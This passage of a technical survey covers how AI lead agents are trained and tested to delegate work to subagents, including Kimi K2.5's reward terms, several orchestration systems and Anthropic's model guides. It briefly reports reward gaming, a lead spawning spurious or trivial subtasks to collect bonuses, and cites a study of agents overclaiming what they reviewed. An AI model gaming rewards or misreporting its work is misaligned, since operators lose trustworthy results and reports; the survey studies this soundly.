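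The survey also found no method that gives credit for deciding not to spawn a subagent. That decision leaves nothing in the record to examine, so any credit for it has to come from the final score and whatever penalty term the developer has included.

### Kimi K2.5: paying for parallel work, then withdrawing the pay

According to the launch post for Kimi K2.5, the model can run up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls on one task, without a developer defining roles or workflows in advance. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report by Moonshot's Kimi Team, calls the training method parallel-agent reinforcement learning, or PARL. The lead agent has tools to create subagents, assign them work, and do work itself.

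Only the lead agent is trained. The subagents run on fixed copies of the model from an intermediate stage of training, and the trainer treats their reports like any other tool result. The Kimi Team explains that a final answer can be right even if some subagents worked badly, or wrong even if some worked well. Updating every agent on the same final score would therefore reward some bad work and discourage some good work. The team also wanted to avoid the instability of training all the agents together. To save computing power, it began with small subagents and later moved to larger ones.

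For a task x and a solution y, the lead's reward is

r_PARL(x, y) = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf(x, y)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are separate from the cost weight λ in Ruan and colleagues' formula. The term r_perf measures the success and quality of the final solution. The other two terms each address a way training can go wrong.

The first failure is serial collapse, in which the lead learns to do everything itself. This may happen because an untrained lead writes poor briefs, so its early attempts at delegation score badly and it stops delegating before its briefs can improve. The term r_parallel counters this by rewarding the lead for starting subagents. This keeps runs with subagents in the training data, but it doesn't estimate what those subagents contributed.

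Rewarding the lead for starting subagents leads to the second failure, spurious parallelism, in which the lead starts many subagents without dividing the task meaningfully. The term r_finish counters this by rewarding the share of assigned subtasks that the subagents complete. The lead could exploit this term too, by assigning trivial subtasks that are sure to finish. The Kimi Team therefore reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end only the quality of the solution is rewarded.

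Moonshot has not published how quickly the weights fall. Zhang points out that the schedule matters because the lead agent can exploit the extra rewards if they last too long, and can return to serial collapse if they end abruptly. Zhang also describes r_parallel as a reward for speedup, but the Kimi Team calls it an instantiation reward, meaning that it rewards starting subagents whether or not they save time. If the Kimi Team's label is accurate, r_parallel by itself does not discourage idle subagents.

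PARL controls time through a measure called critical steps. It divides a run into stages. In each stage t the lead takes some steps of its own, usually one, and may start a group of subagents that work in parallel:

CriticalSteps = Σₜ ( S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t) )

Here S_main(t) is the number of steps the lead takes in stage t, S_sub,i(t) is the number that subagent i takes, and maxᵢ takes the largest subagent count. Suppose the lead takes one step to start three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps. The stage counts as 31 critical steps, although the agents take 53 steps in total. If the lead instead splits the 30-step task between two subagents that take 15 steps each, the stage counts as only 16 critical steps.

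If the lead adds ten subagents that each take five steps and find nothing, the count stays at 31. The Kimi Team says that extra subtasks bring little benefit under this measure. That is true, but they also carry no penalty, and the published reward has no separate term for tokens or money. PARL trains a model to finish quickly, so an operator who pays for every token could reasonably regard some of the resulting behaviour as over-delegation.

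The choice of training tasks also favours delegation. The Kimi Team wrote synthetic prompts that require searching many independent sources at once, or following several lines of reasoning before combining them. It added tasks based on real work, such as analysing long documents and downloading large numbers of files. A single agent would struggle to finish any of these within its limits on steps and tool calls. The prompts contain no instruction to work in parallel, so the model has to discover that this helps. Tasks like these train a model more directly to recognise when parallel work helps than to recognise when to avoid it.

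Accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together during training. This doesn't establish that the extra parallel work caused the higher accuracy, because training directly rewarded parallel work, at least early on.

Moonshot tested the swarm on two search benchmarks. One was WideSearch, which scores how completely and accurately an agent collects many items. Moonshot reports that the swarm raised the WideSearch score from 72.8% to 79.0%. The swarm also reached a given score with one-third to about one-fifth (1/4.5) as many critical steps, which by Moonshot's account means finishing up to 4.5 times faster. Moonshot also reports that running time fell by 80% in separate internal tests.

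The BrowseComp figures in the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, permit a more demanding comparison:

| Setup on BrowseComp | Score |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 60.6 |
| Single agent that manages its context window | 74.9 |
| Agent swarm | 78.4 |

The swarm scores 17.8 points higher than the plain single agent, but 3.5 points higher than a single agent that clears its context window when necessary. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 on the same benchmark showed a similar pattern, with a small advantage for subagents once the single agent had other ways to save space. The comparison also used unequal step limits. On BrowseComp, Moonshot limited the lead agent to 15 steps but allowed each subagent up to 100, so a swarm with dozens of subagents could take thousands of steps.

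These comparisons measure what the swarm adds to the trained model. Measuring what the training added would require testing the same swarm with a lead that had not gone through PARL. Zhang considers PARL the clearest public example of a trained lead agent, but notes that Moonshot has not disclosed enough about its data, optimiser and component tests for others to reproduce it.

Its successor, Kimi K2.6, raised the limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. Moonshot also previewed Claw Groups, which let people and agents from different vendors work on the same job. Zhang treats these as product claims because Moonshot did not describe a new training method with them. If K2.6 learned to delegate under the earlier limit of 100 subagents, its habits may not carry over well to 300. Zhang lists this mismatch between team sizes in training and in use as an unsolved problem.

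### AOrchestra: a lead that only delegates

The system that Ruan and colleagues built, AOrchestra, gives the lead more control over each subagent and no option to do the work itself. The lead defines a subagent by four parts:

- the instruction, I, which states the objective and what counts as success
- the context, C, which contains the information the lead selects for this subtask
- the tools, T, which determine what the subagent can do
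- the model, M, which runs it

For the security review, the lead might tell a subagent to check the login service for unprotected addresses, noting that one address is public on purpose. It might also limit the subagent to reading files and choose a cheap model for it. When the subagent finishes, it returns a summary, any relevant files and any error messages. The lead then defines the next subagent or gives its final answer.

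The lead cannot use ordinary tools, so it never chooses between acting and delegating, although the general formula includes that choice. It can learn what to delegate, how many times, with which context and to which model.

Ruan and colleagues trained the lead in two ways. In the first, they fine-tuned it on expert runs, mainly to improve how it divided the task and what it put in I, C and T. The objective was to reproduce the expert's actions, with no separate term for cost, so the lead could learn to limit cost only from the example runs. The fine-tuning raised the success rate on GAIA by 11.51 percentage points, or 19 of the 165 tasks.

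The second method revises the lead's prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. After each round of runs, another model reads the records, along with their success and cost, and proposes changes to the prompt, which the lead then tries. This raised the GAIA success rate by 3.03 points and reduced the average cost by 18.5%. The gain in accuracy amounts to five tasks, so the saving is the more interesting result. In this method, cost is information given to the model that edits the prompt, and that model has to judge how much accuracy a saving is worth.

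The system's main results come from untrained leads. The table compares AOrchestra with the best other agent framework that Ruan and colleagues tested on the same model, counting only the first attempt at each task.

| Model | Benchmark | AOrchestra | Best other framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | GAIA | 80.0% | 66.1% (OpenHands) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 52.9% | 34.3% (Mini-SWE) |
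| Gemini 3 Flash | SWE-bench Verified | 82.0% | 64.0% (ReAct) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | GAIA | 67.9% | 63.6% (OpenHands) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 31.4% | 30.0% (Mini-SWE) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | SWE-bench Verified | 76.0% | 84.0% (Mini-SWE) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GAIA | 60.6% | 54.5% (OpenHands) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 35.7% | 34.3% (Claude Code) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 70.0% | 68.0% (OpenHands) |

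AOrchestra's large gains all came with Gemini 3 Flash. With the other two models, it gained about 1 to 6 points in five comparisons and lost 8 points in the sixth. Ruan and colleagues report a 16.28% relative improvement over the strongest baseline with Gemini, but their averages, 71.6% against 49.5%, imply about 45%.

Their results for Claude Code also look odd. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it solved 25% of the SWE-bench tasks, while a plain ReAct loop with the same model solved 63%. A gap that large is probably due more to how the researchers set up Claude Code for the test than to its subagents.

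### Uno-Orchestra: answer directly, or decompose and route

*Uno-Orchestra* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) restores the choice not to delegate. Its lead is a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At each turn, the lead can either answer directly, which ends the run, or split the task and delegate the parts. To delegate, it writes a plan that lists the subtasks and their dependencies, and assigns each subtask a worker model and a type of action, such as reasoning step by step, reading a document or running code. Subtasks that don't depend on each other run in parallel. The workers return their results to the lead, which can then revise the plan, repair a failed part or answer.

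Many of these workers do less than the subagents in Claude Code, since an assignment may be a single reasoning request instead of a loop with many tool calls. The system learns both whether to split a task and which of nine commercial models, whose prices differ by a factor of more than 100, should do each part. During reinforcement learning, the lead is given only numbered labels for the workers, and the researchers reshuffle the labels for each task so that the lead can't rely on prior knowledge of well-known models.

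Before training, the researchers gave each task to an untrained version of the lead and to a stronger teacher, and dropped the tasks that the untrained version could solve. They used the tasks that only the teacher solved for the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, for which they collected 61,201 teacher runs from 38 public datasets. They used the tasks that neither could solve for the second stage, reinforcement learning on 2,976 questions with eight attempts at each. A possible drawback is that the filter removes easy tasks, which are the most likely to need no delegation.

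The final reward for a run τ is

R(τ) = b · [(1 − α) + α(1 − ĉ)] + (1 − b) · S

where b is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, ĉ is the run's cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and α is the weight on cost, which the researchers set at 0.1. The term S gives a wrong run up to 0.10 for writing a valid plan. For a correct run the formula reduces to 1 − αĉ, so the most expensive correct answer earns 0.9 and the cheapest earns 1.

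Suppose direct work has almost no cost and succeeds 60% of the time, while delegation has the maximum cost. Leaving S aside, delegation scores higher if it succeeds more than 66.7% of the time, because 0.9 × 66.7% is 60%. A gain of seven percentage points is therefore enough to justify the maximum cost. Unlike the formula with λ, this reward ignores the cost of a wrong run, so the lead can't earn points with low-cost wrong answers, but it also has no reason to use fewer resources on a task it is going to fail.

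Cui and colleagues also modified GRPO to give credit to individual turns. Each turn receives a discounted share of the final reward, plus small rewards for things like a valid format or a repair. The trainer then compares the turn with others that took the same type of action at the same point in other attempts at the task. This makes the comparison fairer but may teach the model less about whether to delegate at all. If direct answers and plans count as different types, the trainer never compares plans with direct answers.

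The reward does affect the decision to stop, for which Zhang found no training method. A direct answer ends the run, and the score subtracts cost from correct runs, so an unnecessary turn before a correct answer lowers the reward. This is close to what Zhang proposed, but the same reward covers every choice in the run, not only stopping.

Uno-Orchestra averaged 77.0% correct on the first attempt across 13 benchmarks, with each benchmark weighted equally. Cui and colleagues compared it with 22 other systems, including AOrchestra and Puppeteer. They report that it scored roughly 16% higher than AgentOrchestra, the strongest workflow system, at about a tenth of the cost per question, and that the gains were largest on tasks involving tools and long reading tasks.

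Much of the saving may come from choosing the right model rather than from deciding when to split a task, so the low cost is limited evidence about delegation. The 13 benchmarks include school and competition mathematics, short programming exercises and multiple-choice knowledge tests, which a single model can often answer without help. Cui and colleagues explain that on simple questions, the lead saves money by sending the whole question to one cheap and competent worker.

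### POrchestra: subagents that return control early

In most systems, a lead discovers that a brief was wrong only when the subagent finishes or runs out of steps. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes POrchestra, a system that lets the subagent interrupt. The subagent can return control to the lead by submitting its result, asking for a revision, or stopping because the line of work has failed. Its message to the lead includes its progress, the change it wants, and the tool results that support the request.

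A security reviewer that finds an unprotected address could then pause and ask the lead whether the address is public on purpose. The lead can change the reviewer's goal, context, tools or step budget, or end its run. After a change, the reviewer continues with everything it has already read. In AOrchestra, the lead would have to wait for the reviewer to finish and then start a new one.

Feng and colleagues use a simple bound to show why a lead agent that waits for a subagent to finish may respond to problems too late. Suppose a subagent needs at least H_min steps for coherent work, a problem is equally likely to appear at any step, and the lead must respond within δ steps to rescue the work. If the lead can respond only after the subagent finishes, the chance that it responds in time is at most δ / H_min. If the work takes 40 steps and the lead must respond within five, that chance is at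 most 12.5%. The bound doesn't account for the effect of interruptions, though, and a subagent that asks too often would fill the lead's context window with the details it was supposed to keep out.

The interruptions also supply training data, through a method called on-policy orchestration distillation, which works in four steps:

1. When a subagent sends feedback, the model that serves as the lead judges whether an earlier decision of the lead caused the problem. An ambiguous goal would count, while a user who changed the requirements halfway through would not.
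2. If the lead was responsible, the model writes advice on how to improve that decision.
3. The trainer adds the advice to the situation in which the lead made the decision. With this hint, the same model acts as a teacher.
4. The trainer adjusts the lead so that, without the hint, its choices move closer to the teacher's. It also uses the final result of the task, giving more weight to runs with higher rewards.

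This provides feedback on individual decisions long before the task ends. Feng and colleagues contrast it with AOrchestra's imitation of expert runs and with the small rewards in Uno-Orchestra, which they say mostly check the form of the output. But the method relies on a model's opinion of what would have worked better instead of running the alternative. It also mainly teaches the lead how to delegate, because a subagent can report a bad brief only after it has been started. The lead in POrchestra cannot do the work itself, so, like the lead in AOrchestra, it never has to decide whether to delegate.

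Feng and colleagues tested POrchestra on three benchmarks, covering research, digital assistance in changing conditions, and software engineering. It raised task success by an average of 9.1% over the strongest baseline. Small lead models trained with the new method had 10.0% higher success on average than those trained with existing methods. Feng and colleagues also report a better balance of cost and performance.

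### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have disclosed

Anthropic has documented how Claude Code starts subagents and how operators can define them. It has also published a case study in which sixteen instances of Claude, working in parallel on a C compiler, wrote about 100,000 lines of code over roughly 2,000 sessions. According to Zhang, as of May 2026 none of this material showed whether Anthropic trains Claude with reinforcement learning to coordinate subagents.

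OpenAI's disclosures about Codex are similar. They describe software that manages several programming agents in parallel, but Zhang found no published account of how OpenAI trains the model for that work. Both companies could train delegation extensively without saying so, so the lack of a published account doesn't show that either relies on prompts alone.

Zhang examined systems from Moonshot, OpenAI and Anthropic in detail, but none from Google, so the survey gives no evidence about how Google trains Gemini to delegate. Ruan and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash, but their results show how well the model performs in someone else's framework, not how Google trained it.

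How a model delegates in a particular product depends on the harness as well as the training. The harness determines what text the model sees and which tools it can call to start subagents. Zhang argues that a model trained through one harness is in practice a different policy from the same model trained through another. A developer who trains a lead agent with one set of subagent tools and releases it with another therefore can't assume that it will delegate the same way.

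## How has the tendency to delegate changed from model to model?

Developers rarely explain how they train a model to delegate, but some describe the resulting behavior in their prompting guides. Anthropic has done this for most of its 2026 models. It says the tendency to delegate fell after Claude Opus 4.6 and rose again with Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, all within about five months. A prompt adjusted to suit one model could therefore make the next one delegate too much or too little.

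### Claude models from February to November 2026

The descriptions in the table are Anthropic's. The effort level is included because it changed along with the models.

| Released | Model | Anthropic's description of its delegation | Default effort level |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | "Strong tendency" to use subagents, sometimes where direct work would do | Not stated |
| April 2026 | Opus 4.7 | Spawns fewer by default than Opus 4.6 | xhigh in Claude Code |
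| Between April and June 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Tends to spawn fewer by default, with no model named for comparison | Not stated; xhigh recommended for coding |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 | Starts parallel subagents "more readily than prior models" | high recommended for most tasks |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Delegates "more readily than prior models" | high |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Often waits for subagents when it could carry on working | high |
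| September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | No change listed | medium |
| September 2026 | Sonnet 5.5 | No change listed | Not stated |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | Differs from earlier models, direction not given | Not stated |

In *Prompting best practices*, a general guide to its current models, Anthropic warns that Opus 4.6 may start a subagent to explore code when a direct text search would be faster and sufficient. The model also explores more before starting work than its predecessors did, and may follow several lines of research that nobody requested. Prompts written for earlier models may be part of the problem. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than those models did, so an instruction to use a tool whenever in doubt can now make the model use it too often.

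According to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026), Opus 4.7 is more selective about when to delegate. It also calls tools less often and reasons more. Because starting a subagent is a tool call, the drop in delegation may just be part of a wider drop in tool use.

The passage in Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* is almost the same as the one for Opus 4.7, including the sample instruction, and Anthropic may have carried it over. It is therefore weak evidence that anyone measured Opus 4.8 separately, and it doesn't show that Opus 4.8 starts fewer subagents than Opus 4.7.

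The advice reverses with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* tells operators to use subagents frequently and says the model is "significantly more dependable" than Opus 4.8 at starting parallel subagents and keeping them going. A model can be good at running subagents without being quick to start them, but Anthropic claims both for Fable 5.

For Opus 5, released about a month later, Anthropic also reports good coordination, with agents rarely overwriting each other's work. But it treats Opus 5's readiness to delegate as something to control, because delegation multiplies cost and time on small tasks.

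These descriptions rank only some of the models. Opus 4.7 delegates less than Opus 4.6, and Opus 5 delegates more than Opus 4.8. It is unclear whether Opus 5 also delegates more than Opus 4.6, because "prior models" is ambiguous. Taken literally, the phrase includes Opus 4.6 and even Fable 5. But Anthropic's list of capability improvements for Opus 5 compares it with Opus 4.8, so the phrase may refer only to that model.

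Fable 5.1 raises a different issue about what the lead agent does after delegating. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* advises operators to let the lead keep working while its subagents run. In the recommended setup, subagents run in the background, much as they do by default in Claude Code, and the lead has a separate tool for waiting when it needs a result. Anthropic reports that on coding tasks this shortens the average completion time, with similar quality, token use and cost. It adds that the model "still often waits", so only the runs in which it keeps working save time.

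Suppose a subagent takes ten minutes to do a security review, and the lead agent has six minutes of unrelated work. A lead that waits for the review before doing its own work finishes after sixteen minutes, while one that works during the review finishes after ten. Both started one subagent, so counting subagents would not distinguish them.

Anthropic's index of its guides does not mention subagents in its summary of the Sonnet 5.5 guide. This is weak evidence that the tendency to delegate has not changed, because the summary of the Fable 5 guide does not mention them either, even though that guide has a whole passage on them. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists the differences in behaviour from Opus 5, and none of them concern delegation. This suggests that Opus 5.5 delegates about as readily as Opus 5, but no published figure confirms it. The question matters to many operators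 because Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for everyday tasks.

Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 also remove one way to override the model's choice. With Opus 5, a programmer could send a request that forced the model to call a particular tool. With the newer models, such a request returns an error, and Anthropic advises stating in the prompt when to use the tool. A programmer can still start subagents from fixed code, but whether the model starts them through its own tool call depends on its tendency to delegate and on the prompt.

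The index lists subagent delegation among the differences between Fable 5.2 and earlier models, but doesn't specify whether Fable 5.2 delegates more, less or just differently. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer asked the model to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days, and the resulting system boots on a laptop. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* gives the same account.

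In another demonstration, a team of about 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. They took 30 hours, while an earlier research version of Claude took 11 days. Mediasat doesn't report how many agents the earlier version used, so it's unclear how much of the speedup came from a better model and how much from a larger team.

Both demonstrations are Anthropic's own and involve very large jobs. They are evidence of how many subagents the model can coordinate, but they don't show whether it would start one to look up a single function. The reports also don't describe any instructions about delegation in the engineer's prompt or harness.

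### OpenAI, Moonshot and Google

OpenAI's documents mostly describe rules about when its products may delegate. Those rules have loosened, since Codex can now delegate without an explicit request from the user. But the documents don't show that OpenAI's newer models are more inclined to delegate.

In its guide to GPT-5.5, OpenAI tells builders of coding agents to be explicit about matters such as subagent delegation, test expectations and when to ask for help. OpenAI doesn't say in the guide whether the model would otherwise delegate too much or too little.

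A rule of this kind hides the model's own tendency to delegate. If a user never asks for subagents and Codex never starts one, the count is zero for every model that Codex runs, however often the model would delegate under other rules. Comparing that zero with a count from Claude Code would compare the two products' policies. To compare the models, a tester would have to run both in a harness that offers a subagent tool and doesn't restrict when they use it.

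The published subagent counts for Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 are maximums, and Moonshot has not published how many subagents either model typically starts on an ordinary task. K2.5 was rewarded early in training for starting subagents, which makes a strong tendency to delegate plausible but doesn't show how strong it is.

Gemini's tendency to delegate is even harder to determine. In Ruan and colleagues' tests, the lead agent had no way to work directly, so the results can't show how often Gemini 3 Flash would choose to delegate instead. There also appears to be no first-hand description of this tendency from Google.

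### The same small task under three models

Suppose a user asks where a codebase calls its login function, and one search and three file reads are enough to answer. The token assumptions are the same as in the earlier worked example. The runs are hypothetical, and the behaviour in the middle column is a guess based on Anthropic's descriptions.

| Model and prompt | Expected behaviour | Tokens read |
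|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, no instruction about subagents | Starts one subagent to search | 73,000 |
| Opus 4.7, no instruction about subagents | Searches directly | 52,000 |
| Opus 5, no instruction about subagents | Starts one subagent to search | 73,000 |
| Opus 5, with an old instruction to verify work with a subagent | Starts one subagent to search and another to repeat the search as a check | 137,000 |

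In the last row, each subagent reads 52,000 tokens. The lead agent reads its prompt three times, with one more report each time, which adds 33,000 tokens. The old instruction therefore adds more tokens than the model's own readiness to delegate. Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 have the same figure because Anthropic's descriptions give no basis for assigning different ones.

### What the reversal does to an inherited prompt

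An operator running Opus 4.6 in February might see too many subagents and add a paragraph telling the model to do simple work directly. In April the operator switches to Opus 4.7, which already starts fewer subagents, but leaves the paragraph in place. The new model handles the login search well, but with the added instruction it may also decline to split up a large job that would benefit from delegation.

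Failing to delegate can be the more expensive mistake. At the cached prices in the earlier worked example, keeping the 60-call job with one agent wastes the equivalent of about 247,000 full-price tokens, while delegating the four-call job wastes 12,000. Wrongly keeping one large job with a single agent therefore wastes as much as wrongly delegating about 21 small ones. The ratio depends on that example's assumptions, which favour the team. An operator whose users mostly ask small questions could still lose more through over-delegation.

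Anthropic warned people who had carefully tuned their prompts for Opus 4.6 about the change in default behaviour. Its sample instruction for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 is to start several subagents at once when the model has to read multiple files. An operator who adopts this instruction might still be using it after moving to Opus 5.

Anthropic says Opus 5 works well with existing Opus 4.8 prompts, but its sample wording for the two models conflicts on delegation. Under the Opus 4.8 wording, the model would use subagents for the login search because it involves three files. Under the Opus 5 wording, the model should use subagents only for large independent tasks and do anything that takes a handful of tool calls itself. An operator who keeps an Opus 4.8 prompt because of Anthropic's general statement could encourage Opus 5 to delegate when it needs to be restrained from doing so.

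Anthropic's advice on checking work also differs between two models released the same summer. For Fable 5, it recommends verifying long-running work with separate subagents that have fresh context, because they tend to do better than a model criticising itself. For Opus 5, it tells operators to delete any instruction to verify with a subagent. The two recommendations may suit different work, since the first is about long autonomous runs and the second is about ordinary prompts. But a firm that uses one shared prompt for both models can't follow both recommendations.

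In its general guide, Anthropic advises treating a technique that names a particular model as measured on that model, and checking it again before applying it to another. For delegation, that means testing the prompt at every upgrade, even those like Opus 5.5 for which the documents list no change.

### Model, effort and harness changed together

There is little reason to doubt that Anthropic saw the tendencies its guides describe. It knows its models better than anyone outside the company, the guides have a practical purpose, and it had no obvious motive to report that two of its models delegate too freely. But the descriptions don't include the number of subagents per task or a list of the tasks, so "more readily" could mean a rise from 10% of tasks to 12%, or from 10% to 60%.

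The effort level is one reason an operator might see something different. When Opus 4.7 arrived, Claude Code automatically ran it at xhigh, a new level between high and max, for users who had never chosen a level. So when users noticed fewer subagents, both the model and the amount of reasoning had changed.

The higher default effort could have pushed the result either way. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 uses tools substantially more in search and coding at high and xhigh effort. If Opus 4.7 behaves the same way, the higher default would have hidden part of the drop in delegation. But a model that reasons for longer may also delegate less, because it finds it can solve the problem without help.

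Using the same named effort level for each model doesn't solve this, because Anthropic warns that the names "don't correspond to the same amount of thinking across models". Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level, but its default level has dropped from high to medium, so a user who keeps the default on both could get more or less thinking from Opus 5.5.

Programmers who use their own harness may also turn thinking on without noticing when they switch from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Opus 4.8 thinks before answering only if the request turns thinking on, whereas Opus 5 thinks by default. A programmer who changes only the model's name in the request may then attribute any change in delegation to the model, when thinking could also have caused it.

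The harness also affects how much a model delegates. Claude Code gives Opus 5 an instruction about delegation, but only when the operator uses Claude Code's standard system prompt. Anthropic tells everyone else to add one, and offers a sample that discourages delegation. If the built-in instruction has the same aim, which seems likely, Opus 5 will delegate less in an ordinary Claude Code session than in an application with a custom prompt.

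New features can increase the use of subagents even when a model tends to delegate less. Anthropic describes Opus 4.8 as tending to start fewer subagents, but on the day it released the model, it also launched dynamic workflows, a Claude Code feature in which the model plans a job and then runs hundreds of parallel subagents in one session. A customer whose plan included the feature could have seen far more subagents that month.

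Other companies adjust the harness for the same purpose. GitHub says it made Copilot CLI, its command-line programming agent, more selective about delegation without adding a setting. In its example of the problem, the agent starts a helper for a simple change, waits for it and stalls, so that one step becomes three. Users may notice fewer subagents after such an update and credit a new model for a change in the harness.

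### A fair measurement

No independent test seems to have counted the subagents that each of these releases starts on the same tasks. Such a test would not be complicated to design, but it would have to hold constant everything that usually changes along with the model.

Which model appears to delegate more can depend on the tasks tested. In an invented example, Model A delegates 60% of the time whatever the task, while Model B delegates mostly on large tasks with independent parts. Model A could then rank higher in a test of small tasks, and Model B in a test of large ones.

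| | Small tasks | Large independent tasks | Overall, if 80% of tasks are small | Overall, if 20% of tasks are small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Model B | 10% | 95% | 27% | 78% |

Model A delegates more readily on the first mix of tasks and Model B on the second, so a claim that one model delegates more readily needs to specify the tasks. The tester should report results separately for small tasks, large tasks with independent parts, and long tasks in which each step depends on the one before.

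Every model should run in the same version of the same harness, with the same tools, subagent descriptions and limits, and with no text about when to delegate. The tester has to inspect the full prompt, since the harness may add such text for only one model. The subagents should all run on one fixed model, because better subagents return better reports, which could change whether the lead agent starts more. A model may also delegate differently when its tools are unlike those it trained with, as Zhang's argument about harnesses implies. Repeating the test in a second harness would show whether this happens.

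The tester should run each model at every available effort level and record how many tokens it spends on thinking, so that models that think a similar amount can be compared. For Opus 4.6 and 4.7, high is the obvious level to start with, since xhigh arrived with 4.7.

The share of runs with at least one subagent shows how often a model delegates, which the average number of subagents per run can obscure. One decision to launch a workflow may produce 300 subagents, and a few such runs would dominate the average. The tester should therefore publish the whole distribution of subagents per run. The tester should also count forks separately and record whether the lead agent kept working while its subagents ran.

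A model can delegate on one attempt at a task and work directly on the next, so comparing models takes many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in delegation from 20% to 30% of runs, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 290 independent runs per model. Repeated runs of one task resemble each other, so a tester would learn little about delegation on other tasks from 290 attempts at the login search.

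A second round of tests should use each product's normal defaults. That would measure what a customer gets after an upgrade, though it wouldn't isolate the model's effect. The difference between the two rounds would indicate how much of a change comes from effort settings and harness instructions.

Operators can run a smaller version of this comparison on their own work. They replay a few dozen typical tasks under the old and new models, first with the inherited prompt and then without its paragraph on delegation, and count the delegations in the session records. A few dozen runs are too few to detect modest changes, but they should be enough to show a change as large as the one from working directly to delegating habitually.

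## How good are models' own decisions to delegate?

A decision to delegate or to work directly is good if it gives a better result on the task than the other choice would have, given the resources each uses. Judging the decision therefore requires knowing how a run that never happened would have gone, which is the problem Zhang described for training. Testers can get around this problem more easily than trainers, because they can repeat a whole task under different rules without scoring every decision inside it.

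Several groups ran such tests in 2026 and found that models delegated too much in some cases and too little in others. Sometimes the same model almost never delegated in one harness but almost always did in another.

### Forced on, forced off and left free

A full test runs each task three ways: with subagents forbidden, with subagents required, and with the choice left to the model. The invented scores below are success minus a penalty for cost. The example model delegates half the time, whatever the task.

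| Task | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required | Model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login search | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Large security audit | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.725 |

The forced runs show which option is better for each task, and the free runs show how often the model chooses it. The model averages 0.725 when it chooses freely, compared with 0.80 if it always chose correctly. It would score higher than 0.725 if its operator required subagents every time. Letting a model choose is worthwhile only if it scores higher on the operator's own mix of tasks than both always requiring subagents and never allowing them.

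The scores with subagents also depend on how well the model delegates. A model that writes poor briefs for its subagents may be right to do a job alone, even if another model should split it.

### Missed delegation in file reviews

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, mainly studied whether agents report honestly on what they have read, but their experiment covers all three conditions. They gave agents five review tasks, ranging from a security audit of a 100-file billing service to a review of a software team's backlog of 519 documents, and planted one to four faults in each. Each review's files fit in the context window of every model in the table, so no model needed subagents for lack of space.

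In the free runs, the prompt did not mention subagents. In 1,200 further runs, it either required or forbade them. Each model had 100 runs per condition. In the table, a review is complete if the lead or its subagents saw at least one distinctive line from every file.

| Model | Free runs with subagents | Complete: free | Complete: forbidden | Complete: required | Planted faults reported: forbidden → required |
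|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61% | 25% | 26% | 43% | 27.7% → 53.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44% | 47% | 43% | 78% | 54.7% → 75.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 39% | 72% | 94% | 69.7% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 22% | 39% | 78% | 44.7% → 58.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 18% | 25% | 36% | 41.3% → 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 41% | 53% | 76% | 61.7% → 82.7% |

Requiring subagents improved both measures for all six models. When Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 were free to choose, they delegated in about half of their runs, yet they completed far fewer reviews than when the prompt required subagents. Judged on quality alone, the models delegated too little. Whether finding the extra faults was worth the extra tokens depends on how much the operator would pay to find them.

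The four zeros are weaker evidence about the models because they may reflect the products' policies more than the models' judgement. According to a bug report that Smyth and colleagues cite, the version of Claude Code they used tells Opus 5 not to call the Agent tool unless the user asks. OpenAI's earlier guide described a similar rule for Codex, which ran the GPT models.

The wording of the instructions affected the results even when Opus 5 used no subagents. It used none in either the free or the forbidden runs, but it completed 39% of reviews in the free runs and 72% in the forbidden runs. In the forbidden runs, Opus 5 was also told to do all the work itself, which apparently made it more thorough. Comparing free runs with required runs would therefore exaggerate what subagents contribute. Comparing forbidden runs with required runs is fairer because both prompts included an explicit instruction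 about how to do the work.

### One engineering task with opposite results

*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a much harder job. Each had 12 hours and four graphics processors (GPUs) to build software that serves a large language model to customers, and was scored on simulated income per GPU-hour. When subagents were optional, neither of the two agents tested started any, and GPT-6.1 Sol repeatedly reminded itself not to use them unless asked. The researchers then required at least five subagent tasks.

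| Agent | Income alone | Cost alone | Income with subagents | Cost with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
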